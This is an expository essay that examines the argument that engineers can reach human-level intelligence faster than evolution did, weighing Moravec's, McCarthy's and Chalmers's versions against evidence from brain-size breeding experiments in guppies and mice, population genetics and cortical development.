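# Evolution and engineering as routes to intelligence: brain size, cortical layers and the time from mouse to human

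## The argument and the terms it uses

The evolutionary argument holds that because natural selection produced human minds without any plan, engineers, who can plan, can probably produce comparable minds, and sooner. It relies on a contrast between how engineering and evolution change a thinking system. An engineer can make an artificial neural network ten times larger by changing a number in a configuration file and paying for the extra computing. In a population of mice, brains change over generations because mice inherit slightly different brains and some leave more offspring than others, which makes the successful parents' variants more common in the next generation. Selection enlarges the brains only if larger brains help mice leave more offspring.

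How much the contrast between evolution and engineering proves depends mostly on biology, specifically on what changes selection can make to a brain, what trade-offs they involve, and how fast they can happen. "Design" here always means the work of human engineers, who choose the structure of an artificial system to achieve a goal. It does not refer to intelligent design, the religious doctrine that living things had a purposeful maker.

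### Brains, networks and genes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own signal when their combined input is strong enough. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects another. A human has very roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse, according to *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022).

The neocortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain, smooth in a mouse and folded in a human. Its neurons lie in bands parallel to the surface, called cortical layers, each with its own typical cells and connections. Anatomists usually count six layers. A cortical area is a patch of the sheet with its own inputs, outputs and function. For example, the primary visual area processes signals from the eyes.

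An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through many simple connected units. A network layer is a set of these units that performs one processing step, taking in numbers from the layer before and passing its results to the next. It is not the counterpart of a cortical layer, so a network with a hundred layers is not more advanced than the six-layered cortex just because it has more of them. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that even the general resemblance between brains and networks, that both learn by processing information across layers of connected nodes, breaks down on inspection. The researcher Leo Kozachkov told the magazine that artificial networks are "huge simplifications".

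A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a molecule, usually a protein. A mutation is a change in the DNA, and offspring can inherit it if it occurs in an egg or sperm cell. Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants become more common over generations because their carriers have more offspring. Genes shape the brain's size and structure by guiding the growth of the embryo, not by specifying each neuron and connection.

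### The premises

Put in full, and aimed at the stretch between a mouse and a human, the argument runs as follows.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Natural selection has no foresight, and it cannot freely set the size, connections or architecture of a brain.
3. Much of the time that evolution took is due to this limitation.
4. A designer of artificial systems can set size, connections and architecture directly.
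5. So a designer could cover the distance from mouse to human far faster than evolution did.

Humans and mice share a distant ancestor, and "from mouse to human" refers to the difference in ability and structure between them, not to a line of descent.

Hardly any scientist disputes the first premise. The second concerns genetics and embryos, and biologists can test much of it. The third is harder to test because it is about why evolution took as long as it did, and nobody can rerun that history with a less short-sighted process to see how much time it would save.

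The fourth premise also does not establish the conclusion, because engineers could be able to change a parameter without knowing what value to give it. This matters because size is not the whole difference between a mouse and a human. A cow's brain is well over a hundred times the size of a mouse's, but Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* observes that the cow is no smarter. A designer therefore needs either some understanding of what to build or a search method that finds it. The argument supplies neither, so its conclusion depends on the further assumption that engineers can get one of them.

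### Moravec and the comparison with flight

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He noted that vertebrates and molluscs both descend from something like a hydra, an animal with two layers of cells and a primitive nerve net, and that both branches produced clever animals. He described a filmed octopus that, after several failed attempts, pulled the cork from a sunken fishbowl to reach the lobster inside. Birds rely on forebrain regions that mammals lack for kinds of learning that, in mammals, improve with a larger cortex. Moravec thought that if evolution had reached intelligence more than once, by different anatomical routes, intelligence might be easier to construct than people assumed, and that the examples should give us "great confidence".

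Moravec also tied behaviour to neuron counts: about a thousand for a slug, a million for a bee, a billion for vision that forms images, and a hundred billion for anything near human intelligence. These figures are rough, since mice see images with a tenth of a billion neurons or fewer, but they show why the argument so often becomes one about size.

His best-known comparison is with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and machines far surpassed them within a few decades of the first successes. In his account, what had been missing was power. Flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" with too little power for the weight, but with enough, he joked, a shingle will fly, and the finer points of aerodynamics can wait until there are bad aeroplanes to learn from. He thought intelligence depended on computing power in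 the same way.

The comparison with flight does show that engineers need not follow biology's path. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes an imagined sceptic who objects that birds took billions of generations of billions of individuals, so builders of flying machines might have to breed populations of machines and let most of them crash. Engineers built working aircraft without doing this. Still, flight is one case, and people compare it with intelligence already knowing that engineers succeeded. AI Impacts (2020) studied the question more systematically, scoring animals and machines on set measures of flight as part of a wider comparison of engineers with evolution.

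Moravec held that cultural and biological evolution are essentially one process: try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes. Both can save trials by working in stages. Suppose a device has thirty parts and each part comes in two versions. Testing every combination takes 2³⁰ trials, about a billion. If the device is built instead as six subassemblies of five parts, each subassembly needs 2⁵ = 32 trials, or 192 in all, and fitting the six together takes perhaps 2⁶ = 64 more. The result may fall short of the best possible device, but it takes only 256 trials. Evolution also works this way, having built proteins from amino acids, cells from proteins and animals from cells. On Moravec's account, people outpace evolution because they can also predict simple outcomes before trying them and exchange ideas on a massive scale between lines of work. Premise 2 therefore needs its clause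 about foresight, since working in stages does not distinguish a designer from natural selection.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He used this point, which is premise 2, to argue against Moravec that machines need not run on nerve nets just because animals do. He also observed that most of the two billion years of evolution was apparently spent on the lower levels, perhaps even on single cells before sex evolved. If so, much of that time had nothing to do with brains, and skipping it would not help an engineer get from mouse to human any faster. McCarthy also doubted Moravec's central thesis, and thought that even a billion times the computing power of 1976 might not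 be enough with the ideas of the time.

Moravec, who made the argument repeatedly, stated explicitly in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that if something evolved, then designing its equal is "not an impossibly difficult task". He added the converse, that we should not expect to find anything in nature that is too difficult for our technology to build. Taken literally, the converse was false when he wrote it, since no laboratory could build a bee. The inference has to be qualified with "eventually", and it then doesn't establish how soon we could match what evolved.

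Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that the information capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, compared the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian, counted in neurons, with the memory of common large computers since the 1940s, counted in bits. The computers grew about as much in each decade as nervous systems had in each hundred million years, which gives the factor of ten million. He admitted that pairing a bit with a neuron was arbitrary, but replied that a different pairing would shift the curve without changing its slope. He is right about the slope, but it measures only the growth of capacity. An ordinary laptop has the hundred billion bits of memory (about 12 gigabytes) that he matched to a human brain, and nobody considers it a mind.

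In the same article, Moravec conceded a point that counts against premise 2. He wrote that when large animals die out, their smaller relatives can rapidly "re-evolve" size through simple mutations in regulator genes, which control other genes.

### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument its standard philosophical form. His first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. His second is that if evolution did so, then we can produce artificial intelligence before long. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be artificial intelligence before long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works "without requiring any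 antecedent intelligence or forethought", so people, who have both, should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster.

This is a weaker claim than the numbered argument above. Chalmers did not discuss brain size or cortical layers, and his conclusion holds even if selection can enlarge a brain quite easily. He defined superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

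Later in his paper, he called a method of making intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the standard method of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible. Machine learning probably is, because a researcher with a working system can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

Chalmers noted that a critic might say evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore suggested inserting "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, which makes the second more plausible and moves the dispute to the first. Luck is the most serious of these objections. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that any species able to ask how easily intelligence evolves will find that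 it evolved on its own planet, even if it does so on almost no others. They called this an observation selection effect, and it makes our existence only weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

They also distinguished two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success is a sign that the problem is not too hard, and engineers are expected to solve it by whatever means. The second relies on rerunning evolution itself on computers, and they calculated that a straightforward rerun was far out of reach. They noted that the first version needs independent grounds for optimism about engineers, and that enough such optimism makes the appeal to evolution unnecessary. This is again the gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. The outline in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* makes a related distinction between how difficulty rises for evolution, for human engineers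 and for AI engineers, and calls the three curves "almost certainly different".

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers agreed with Shulman and Bostrom that selection effects do not undercut the evidence from the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses. But he judged that doubts about luck and complexity were enough to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role", behind an argument from copying the human brain in software.

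### Three readings of "cannot freely"

Premise 2 is that selection cannot freely set the features of a brain. That could mean that selection cannot make a given change at all, that it can do so only by making the animal worse off in some other way, or that it can do so only slowly. Each reading needs different evidence and implies a different advantage for a designer. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) offer a way to sort these readings in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, which is about human enhancement. For any proposed improvement, they ask why we have not already evolved it.

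Evolution has no way to reach some designs. It could probably never have given animals titanium skeletons or silicon chips. But it could clearly increase brain size, since brains in the human lineage grew quickly. Bostrom and colleagues cite this growth as a sign that fairly simple genetic mechanisms control size. The strongest reading of premise 2 is therefore false for size. It may still be true for architecture, because a change may lie beyond a local optimum, a state that every small change makes worse although some large change would improve it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the appendix. Losing it altogether might have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more often, so selection may be unable to remove it gradually. An engineer can work backwards from the goal and make all the changes at once. Embryology and comparisons between species could help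 determine whether an extra cortical layer or a new pattern of connections lies beyond a local optimum.

On the second reading, selection can enlarge a brain, but only with disadvantages to the animal. The human brain is 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, adds further disadvantages. A variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E, for example, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and lowers the incidence of childhood diarrhoea. Measurements of energy use, growth and fertility are relevant to this reading, as are experiments that breed animals for larger brains and record what else changes. The reading also changes what can be claimed in premise 3, because if mice kept small brains since these were advantageous, selection was not failing at anything.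 Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about dangerous surroundings, where short lives leave little time for the benefits of learning to outweigh its disadvantages. A designer avoids these biological constraints but has to pay for hardware and electricity. The designer's advantage here comes as much from aiming for intelligence as from having better tools.

The third reading concerns time alone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent, which takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one copy in ten thousand to half the population. Each generation multiplies the ratio of the new variant to the old by about 1.001, and that ratio has to rise 9,999-fold, which takes ln 9,999 ÷ ln 1.001, or roughly 9,200, generations. At 25 years to a generation, that is 230,000 years for one variant, though selection can work on many variants at once. They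 call the mutation recessive, meaning that it helps only animals with two copies, but the figure fits a mutation that helps animals with even one copy. A truly recessive mutation would take about ten million generations, because animals with two copies would be very rare at first. Breeding experiments and fossil skulls show how fast brain size has actually changed.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that such categories are "not sharply separable". A change that requires several lucky mutations to coincide is impossible over a thousand generations but may only be slow over a hundred million. Different features of the same brain can also fall into different categories, as when its size responds to selection within a few generations but its layering does not change.

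## How natural selection changes brain size, and what it cannot do

Animal breeders predict how far one generation of selection will move a trait with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the difference between the average of the animals that become parents and the average of the whole population they come from. R is the response to selection, the difference between the offspring's average and the average of that same population. The term h² is the heritability, the share of the trait's variation that is due to genetic differences, and it lies between 0 and 1. (The exponent is only part of the symbol.)

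For *Genetic Analysis of Variation in Neuron Number*, Strom weighed the brains of more than 500 mice from a single cross. After corrections for age, sex, body weight and litter, the brains averaged 475 milligrams, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 21. If a breeder kept only the fifth with the heaviest brains as parents, their brains would average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, assuming a bell-shaped distribution, so S would be about 29 milligrams. Strom estimated the heritability in this cross at 0.24, so the next generation's brains would be heavier by about 7 milligrams (R), or 1.5 per cent.

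That is an upper limit, because Strom's method for crosses counts all genetic differences and the equation needs only the additive part. A variant has an additive effect if it adds about the same amount whatever other variants the animal carries. Other effects depend on particular combinations of variants, which parents break up when each passes on half of its genes.

A heritability estimate also applies only to a particular population in a particular environment. Earlier studies of mouse brain weight put heritability near 0.70. Strom found 0.51 across inbred strains after corrections, and 0.24 to 0.32 in four crosses. Within a single inbred strain it is close to zero, because twenty or more generations of mating brothers with sisters have made the animals genetically almost identical. Their brains still differ in weight by a few per cent, but breeding from the mice with the heaviest brains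 would not increase brain weight in the next generation.

The equation also applies to natural selection, where S is the difference between the average brain size weighted by each animal's number of offspring and the unweighted average. If mice with larger brains leave as many offspring as the others, on average, S is zero and brains stay the same size, however heritable brain size is.

### Breeding for larger and smaller brains

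The most thorough test of the equation on brains comes from guppies, small fish that breed quickly. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, started with the laboratory descendants of more than 500 wild fish from Trinidad. They set up three populations of 75 breeding pairs and drew two lines from each, one selected for large brains and one for small. Because they couldn't weigh a living guppy's brain, they let each pair produce at least two clutches, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. To avoid simply breeding bigger fish, they scored each parent by how far its brain mass was above or below what its body length predicted. They added the two parents' scores and bred the next generation from the offspring of roughly the top fifth of pairs in the large-brain lines and the bottom fifth in the small-brain lines.

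After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size, but their bodies did not differ. The difference in brain size was 13.6 per cent in the fourth generation (Corral-López, Garate-Olaizola and colleagues, 2017, *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*) and 15.4 per cent in the fifth. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, counted the neurons and found 11.9 per cent more in the large-brained fish. The extra mass was therefore mostly ordinary nervous tissue, with neurons packed only slightly less densely.

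The response was fast because the founding fish already carried the necessary variants. Two generations leave almost no time for new mutations, and all three populations changed in the same way. The response also seems to have slowed. At the initial pace, the difference would have exceeded 22 per cent by the fifth generation, but a separate estimate for that generation is only about 12.5 per cent, compared with 13.8 per cent in males sampled in the third. These figures come from different samples, so some of the slowing may be noise.

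Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, looked for the genes responsible. They compared gene activity in the forebrains of adult fish from the two kinds of line. Only *Angiopoietin-1*, which regulates the growth of blood vessels, differed clearly, and it was more active in the large-brained fish. When they partly blocked the gene in zebrafish embryos, the larvae had smaller brains, and adding the gene's RNA (the working copy from which cells make the protein) restored brain size. They suggest that the genetics of brain size in these fish may be surprisingly simple. The zebrafish experiment shows that a brain needs enough of this protein to reach its normal size, but not that more of it makes a larger brain. They also found no consistent difference between the lines in the protein-coding part of the gene,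 so the variants that selection favoured may lie elsewhere and raise its activity indirectly.

Several groups have also bred mice for brain weight. A group in Moscow ran three such experiments and continued the third for 22 generations. They then let the large-brained and small-brained lines breed at random for another 15 generations, and the difference in brain weight persisted. Evidently nothing returned the brains to their old size in the laboratory, where mice are fed and face no predators.

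### Do the larger brains work better?

The guppy breeders, like a designer who enlarges a brain, wanted more ability. In their first test, they trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols, then showed both cards without food and recorded which one each fish approached first. Large-brained females chose the correct card more often than small-brained females.

The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied to each of their objections in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Healy and Rowe suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so might have had no chance to learn. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that the fish were fed only during training and that all of them ate every day. Healy and Rowe also thought the large-brained fish might have had an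 inborn preference for four symbols, but untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference. They suggested that a brain that uses more energy might make a fish hungrier and keener to learn, but in a separate trial with 24 females, the two kinds of fish were about equally ready to eat. They also objected that the symbols changed size between training and testing. This is a standard precaution to stop fish from going by the size of the symbols, and it could more easily hide a difference between the two kinds of fish than produce one.

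The last objection was that a larger visual region might make the cards easier for large-brained fish to see. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the brain's regions had kept their proportions. Corral-López and colleagues later tested eyesight directly by projecting moving stripes around 60 fish and recording whether the fish turned to follow them. The large-brained fish had slightly larger eyes but did not see finer detail, which answers the objection fairly well. The reply about feeding is weaker, because a fish can eat every day without looking at both cards.

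Large-brained fish had a narrower advantage in later tests. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males were faster to learn the route through a maze to a female. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, trained 96 females to find food under a disc of one colour, then changed the rewarded colour ten times. An animal that learns to switch colours as soon as the old one stops yielding food should need fewer trials after each change. Both large- and small-brained fish got worse instead, and by the end they chose correctly only 63 to 68 per cent of the time. Since no fish learned to do this, the test cannot show whether a larger brain helps animals that can.

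Boussard and colleagues did find that large-brained female fish learned faster within each stage. These fish also made more errors on the first trial after a switch. The researchers infer that the fish remembered the old colour better, but a fish that merely persisted in its habits would make the same errors.

The results from mice conflict. John Fuller's laboratory bred lines of mice for high, medium and low brain weight. The lines differed in how fast they learned mazes and other tasks, but heavier brains did not go consistently with faster learning. The Moscow group, however, reports that large-brained mice did better on a puzzle that requires an animal to grasp that a hidden object still exists. Thomas Roderick, Richard Wimer and colleagues also bred mice for brain weight, but Corral-López and colleagues point out that some of the founding mice carried a disease of the retina, which became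 more common in the small-brained lines. Mice from those lines may therefore fail visual tasks because they are blind rather than because they are less intelligent.

The Moscow group also selected mice for high scores on a cognitive task, and brain weight rose in the selected strain. This is closer to natural selection, which acts on what an animal does and changes the brain only as a consequence. Enlarging a brain by 10 or 15 per cent within one species probably helps some kinds of learning a little. None of these experiments produced a new kind of ability.

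### What came with the larger brains

Pleiotropy appeared in the guppies almost at once. Large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, put the reduction in gut size at 8 per cent in females and 20 per cent in males. The fish did not compensate by eating significantly more or by extracting more energy from their food, although the energy finding rests on only twelve measurements. Large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks but caught up by adulthood.

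Selection on brain size changed behaviour and appearance too. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, linked larger brains to a bolder, more active temperament, and large-brained males became more colourful. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, released 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, added a predatory fish to each, and counted the survivors every week. Large-brained females survived 13.5 per cent longer on average than small-brained ones. Larger brains did not improve survival in males, perhaps because the males' brighter colours attracted the predator and offset the benefit.

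Larger brains helped females escape, had no measurable benefit for males, and reduced the number of young. Whether they would spread in a river depends on the net effect, which will differ between rivers with many predators and rivers with few. Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who helped develop the idea that brains compete with guts for energy, told National Geographic (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*) that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and would like to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

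In mice, the strongest side effect of selecting for larger brains is larger bodies. Strom found that body weight alone accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in brain weight across inbred strains. Hormones and growth factors that circulate through a young mouse enlarge its brain and other organs together. A breeder who chose mice by brain weight alone would therefore get larger mice, and part of the gain in brain weight would come from their larger body size.

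### Breeding speed and fossil speed

The guppy results allow a rough estimate of how fast selection could increase brain mass from that of a mouse to that of a human. A mouse brain weighs about 0.45 grams and a human brain about 1,350, a ratio of 3,000. The large-brained and small-brained guppy lines differed by 9 per cent after two generations. If both moved equally far in opposite directions, the large-brained lines gained about 2.25 per cent a generation. Compounded at that rate, a 3,000-fold increase would take ln 3,000 ÷ ln 1.0225, or about 360, generations.

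The assumption that both lines changed equally is doubtful. Chen and colleagues compared them with the original, unselected stock after three generations and found that the large-brained fish were only about 4 per cent above it in brain size. That is 1.3 per cent a generation, which raises the estimate to about 600 generations, or 150 years at four mouse generations a year. The comparison is itself imperfect, because the unselected fish lived in crowded tanks and the selected fish in pairs.

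Nobody could carry out this programme. The response to selection would stop long before the end, and a 25-gram mouse could not carry or feed a 1.35-kilogram brain, or give birth to young that have one. The figure shows how fast selection works at the start, when variation is plentiful and the breeder selects only for brain size.

Brains grew far more slowly in the human lineage. About three million years ago the australopithecines, early relatives of our genus, had brains of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, a third of the size of ours. At 25 years to a generation, brains took some 120,000 generations to triple, an average gain of less than a thousandth of one per cent per generation. At the guppy breeders' rate of 1.3 per cent a generation, which is more than a thousand times faster, tripling would take about 85 generations.

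By the breeder's equation, the slower response must come from lower heritability, a smaller selection differential, or both. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that the selection differential for human brain weight was only 0.0004 per generation during the Pleistocene, which began about 2.6 million years ago. If the unit is the standard deviation, the guppy breeders selected about 2,500 times as strongly, since breeding from the top fifth of pairs gives a differential of about one standard deviation. The estimate cannot settle the question because researchers have no direct record of which Pleistocene people had more children. They infer the differential from the growth in fossil brain size and an assumed heritability.

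Studies of living animals give better grounds for attributing slow brain growth to weak selection. Brain weight is substantially heritable in mice, and its heritability was 0.75 in a colony of rhesus macaques. If our ancestors were at all similar, they had plenty of heritable variation, and their brains grew slowly because larger brains brought only a small net advantage in offspring. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) also reports, from a review of published field studies, that selection to increase or decrease a trait is fairly weak for most traits in most species. An average growth rate over 120,000 generations can also hide short periods of rapid growth separated by long periods of none.

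A breeder selecting the same animals for brain size, with no better genetic tools, could apparently have enlarged their brains much faster than evolution did, at least at first. Much of the difference is that the breeder would be aiming for size, while for most of those three million years a slightly larger brain must have added very few offspring. This weakens the evolutionary argument where size is concerned, because its third premise attributes much of the time evolution took to what selection cannot do.

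### The supply of variation

Selection can only act on variants that exist. Strom's 27 inbred mouse strains had average brain weights from 403 to 495 milligrams, and wild mice of the same genus ranged from 303 to 454. No single mouse carries all the variants that increase brain weight, so breeding can bring more of them together and produce heavier brains than any in the original population, but only up to a limit.

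A simple model gives a rough upper limit on the brain size that selection can reach using existing variants. The model assumes that *n* genes affect brain weight equally and additively, and that each has an enlarging and a reducing version, equally common. An animal with every enlarging version is √(2*n*) genetic standard deviations above the average. (Each enlarging copy adds an amount *a*, so this animal is *na* above the mean, and the standard deviation is *a*√(*n*/2).) In Strom's cross the genetic part of the standard deviation was about 10 milligrams. With a hundred genes, the limit is 14 standard deviations above the average, or a brain of about 620 milligrams. With ten thousand genes, it is only about 1.9 grams. If the effects multiply instead of adding, ten thousand genes might give 10 grams, about the size of a rabbit's brain. Reshuffling the variants that mice already have will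 never produce a human-sized brain.

The rest has to come from new mutations, which arrive slowly. For many measured traits, mutation adds genetic variation each generation equal to about a thousandth of the variation that the environment causes. A population that had used up its variation would need on the order of a thousand generations to return to a heritability of one half, a wait that an engineer enlarging a network does not face. The slow supply of mutations is the most important reason nobody can extrapolate from five generations of guppies to six hundred of mice.

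### How a new variant spreads

A useful mutation begins as a single copy and has to become common. If its carriers leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as the others, and it starts at frequency *p*₀, its frequency after *t* generations follows the logistic curve:

p(t) = p₀eˢᵗ ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀eˢᵗ)

The frequency reaches one half when eˢᵗ equals (1 − p₀) ÷ p₀, that is, when t = ln[(1 − p₀) ÷ p₀] ÷ s. For the earlier example of a 0.1 per cent advantage, this gives the same 9,200 generations. Bostrom and Sandberg add that an advantage of 10 per cent shortens the time to only 92 generations. The time is inversely proportional to the advantage, so weak selection also makes this stage slower.

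The formula leaves out luck, which decides the fate of most new mutations. A carrier may die young or happen to pass on the other copy of the gene. In a large population, a mutation with a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of surviving these early accidents. If the advantage is 0.1 per cent, the population loses about 499 out of every 500 such mutations.

Despite these long times, the guppies could change in two generations because many variants were already fairly common in the founding stock. If fifty of them each became slightly more frequent at once, the average brain would grow noticeably, even though no single variant had come close to taking over. Selection takes much longer to spread one rare variant through a population than to make many common ones slightly more frequent.

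### Inability, traps and lag

Bostrom and Sandberg sort the limits on what selection can do into fundamental inability, entrapment in a local optimum, and evolutionary lag. The first limit is chemical. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy that cells get from breaking down ATP, the molecule that powers most of their chemistry, so animals are unlikely to evolve diamond teeth. Bostrom and Sandberg warn against using this explanation too freely. If biology could reach the same result by other means, we still have to ask why it has not. For instance, animals' inability to make silicon chips does not show that they cannot evolve faster or more accurate calculation.

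The slow growth of our ancestors' brains seems to be mostly a lag in natural selection's response, or no failure of selection at all if larger brains were not worth having. For the brain's architecture, the most important limit is that selection can get stuck at a local optimum, because new structures may need several changes that are useful only together.

How long that takes depends on the mutations' effects on fitness, the population size and the mutation rate. Suppose that two particular mutations in the same gene together raise fitness by 1 per cent, but the one that must come first lowers it by 1 per cent when alone. The population holds a million copies of the gene, and each mutation arises once in a hundred million copies per generation.

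- The harmful mutation appears 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.01 times a generation, or once in a hundred generations.
- Selection removes it, but slowly. With a disadvantage of 1 per cent, each new occurrence leaves about 100 copies in total, added up over all the generations before it dies out.
- Each of these copies has a chance of one in a hundred million of acquiring the second mutation, so the pair comes together in one out of a million occurrences.
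- The pair, once formed, has a 2 per cent chance of surviving its early accidents.

Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.000001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per generation, or an average wait of five billion generations. A single mutation with the same 1 per cent benefit would take about 5,000 generations to arise and become established, so having to pass through one slightly harmful step makes the wait a million times longer.

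The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a thousand different pairs of mutations would do equally well, the wait falls to five million generations, which mammals have had time for. If the first mutation is harmless instead of harmful, it lasts longer and the wait is shorter still. Critics of evolution sometimes conclude from calculations like this one that complex organs could not have evolved, because they mistakenly treat the one solution we observe as the only one that could have worked.

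Pleiotropy can create a similar trap. If a variant enlarges the brain and also reduces fertility, keeping the larger brain without losing fertility would be best but requires a further change. Bostrom and Sandberg note that populations usually evolve modifier genes that counteract the harmful effect, but that this can take a long time.

Sexual inheritance also limits what selection can achieve. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant do better than people with two copies or none. The best population there would consist entirely of people with one copy, but selection between the sickle-cell and normal variants cannot maintain such a population, because when two people with one copy have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and develop severe anaemia.

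Competition within a species can also keep a population in a state that is bad for it. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the peacock's tail. All peacocks might do better with smaller tails, but if only one male had a smaller tail, he would find no mate.

### How much selection can write into a genome

Selection can also supply only so much information per generation, whatever the trait. Suppose a pair of mice raises sixteen young. For the population to stay the same size, an average of two must survive to breed. If every death depended on the animal's genes, selection would choose one in eight, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information per generation. Cold, disease and bad luck kill many young regardless of their genes, so the true figure is lower, and that figure covers all the animal's traits together.

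Bostrom and Sandberg cite Robert Worden's 1995 paper for the claim that natural selection can encode only a few bits per generation. Worden argued that any one part of the animal, such as the brain, usually gains only a small fraction of a bit per generation. He concluded that human and chimpanzee brains can differ by at most about five kilobytes of genetic design information. If he was right, whatever makes human brains special must be a short set of changes to the ape brain, and an engineer who already had an ape brain would not need to add much.

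The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher limit with a different model. He imagined a genome of *G* sites, each either good or bad, in a population where the less fit half fails to breed. The population gains about one good site per generation without sex, but with sex it can gain on the order of √*G*, or about 10,000 for a genome of a hundred million sites. Sex speeds up the gain because it combines good variants from different parents, so selection can favour many of them at once. The model describes the best case, because it assumes that each site contributes to fitness independently and that only the least fit fail to breed. MacKay's measure also differs from Worden's, since MacKay counted improved sites, while Worden's bits measure how much selection has specified about the animal.

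Neither limit applies to how much a brain can improve per bit, which may vary enormously. One variant that prolongs cell division in the embryo could enlarge the whole brain, while a thousand others might have no measurable effect. A slow rate of adding information to the genome matters less if the genome already contains a system in which small changes have large, useful effects.

Some biologists think that selection itself shapes genetic systems so that more mutations are useful. In 1996 Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued that the way genes affect traits also evolves. If most genes affect only one group of related parts, a mutation can improve that group without damaging the rest of the animal, and a larger share of mutations will be useful. In 2016 Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry pointed out that when selection adjusts how strongly genes regulate one another, it changes the gene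 network much as learning changes the connections in a neural network. A population that has adapted to many related environments may therefore produce offspring that vary in ways that suit a new one, just as a trained neural network can handle examples that were not in its training data.

If they are right, "blind" is too strong a word for the variation that selection works on, although each mutation still occurs regardless of whether it is useful. But past selection can only prepare a lineage for conditions that resemble its past. Selection for the ability to evolve is also likely to be weak, because the benefits arrive many generations later, when sex may have separated the genes responsible from the improvements they made possible. Such selection also does little for a change like the harmful pair of mutations above, unless gene regulation happens to offer another route.

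The guppy results are consistent with the idea, at least for brain size. When the breeders selected for total brain mass, the eleven major regions of the brain grew in proportion, and the number of neurons rose nearly as much as the mass. The way a fish embryo grows already links the regions, so the breeders didn't have to coordinate their enlargement. The same link could make it harder for selection to enlarge one region without the others.

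## How a developing embryo builds a larger cortex

Selection can enlarge a brain only by changing how the embryo grows it. Most neurons of the neocortex form before birth from dividing cells called progenitors. These cells at first make up a thin sheet around a fluid-filled cavity in the embryo's brain. Early on, a progenitor typically divides into two more progenitors, so the sheet doubles with each round of division and spreads sideways. Later, a progenitor typically divides into one progenitor and one other cell, which either becomes a neuron or divides again to produce neurons. The new neurons move outwards from the cavity along the fibres of radial glia, which are progenitors that stretch from the cavity to the brain's outer surface.

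The neuroscientist Pasko Rakic based his radial unit hypothesis, published in 1988, on this sequence. He proposed that the descendants of each small group of progenitors stack in a column above it. The area of the cortex would then depend on the number of progenitors at the start of neuron production, which sets the number of columns. Its thickness would depend on how long neuron production lasts, which sets the number of neurons in each column. This fits the difference between mice and humans well, since the human cortex has roughly a thousand times the area of a mouse's but is only two or three times as thick.

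Kelava, Lewitus and Huttner (2013), in *The secondary loss of gyrencephaly as an example of evolutionary phenotypical reversal*, attribute this to wiring, arguing that a much thicker sheet would not suit the cortex's pattern of connections, so in lineages that needed more neurons the sheet expanded in area and folded to fit the head. The skull doesn't cause the folding in each embryo, though, since the brains of sheep embryos folded much as usual after experimenters removed part of the skull.

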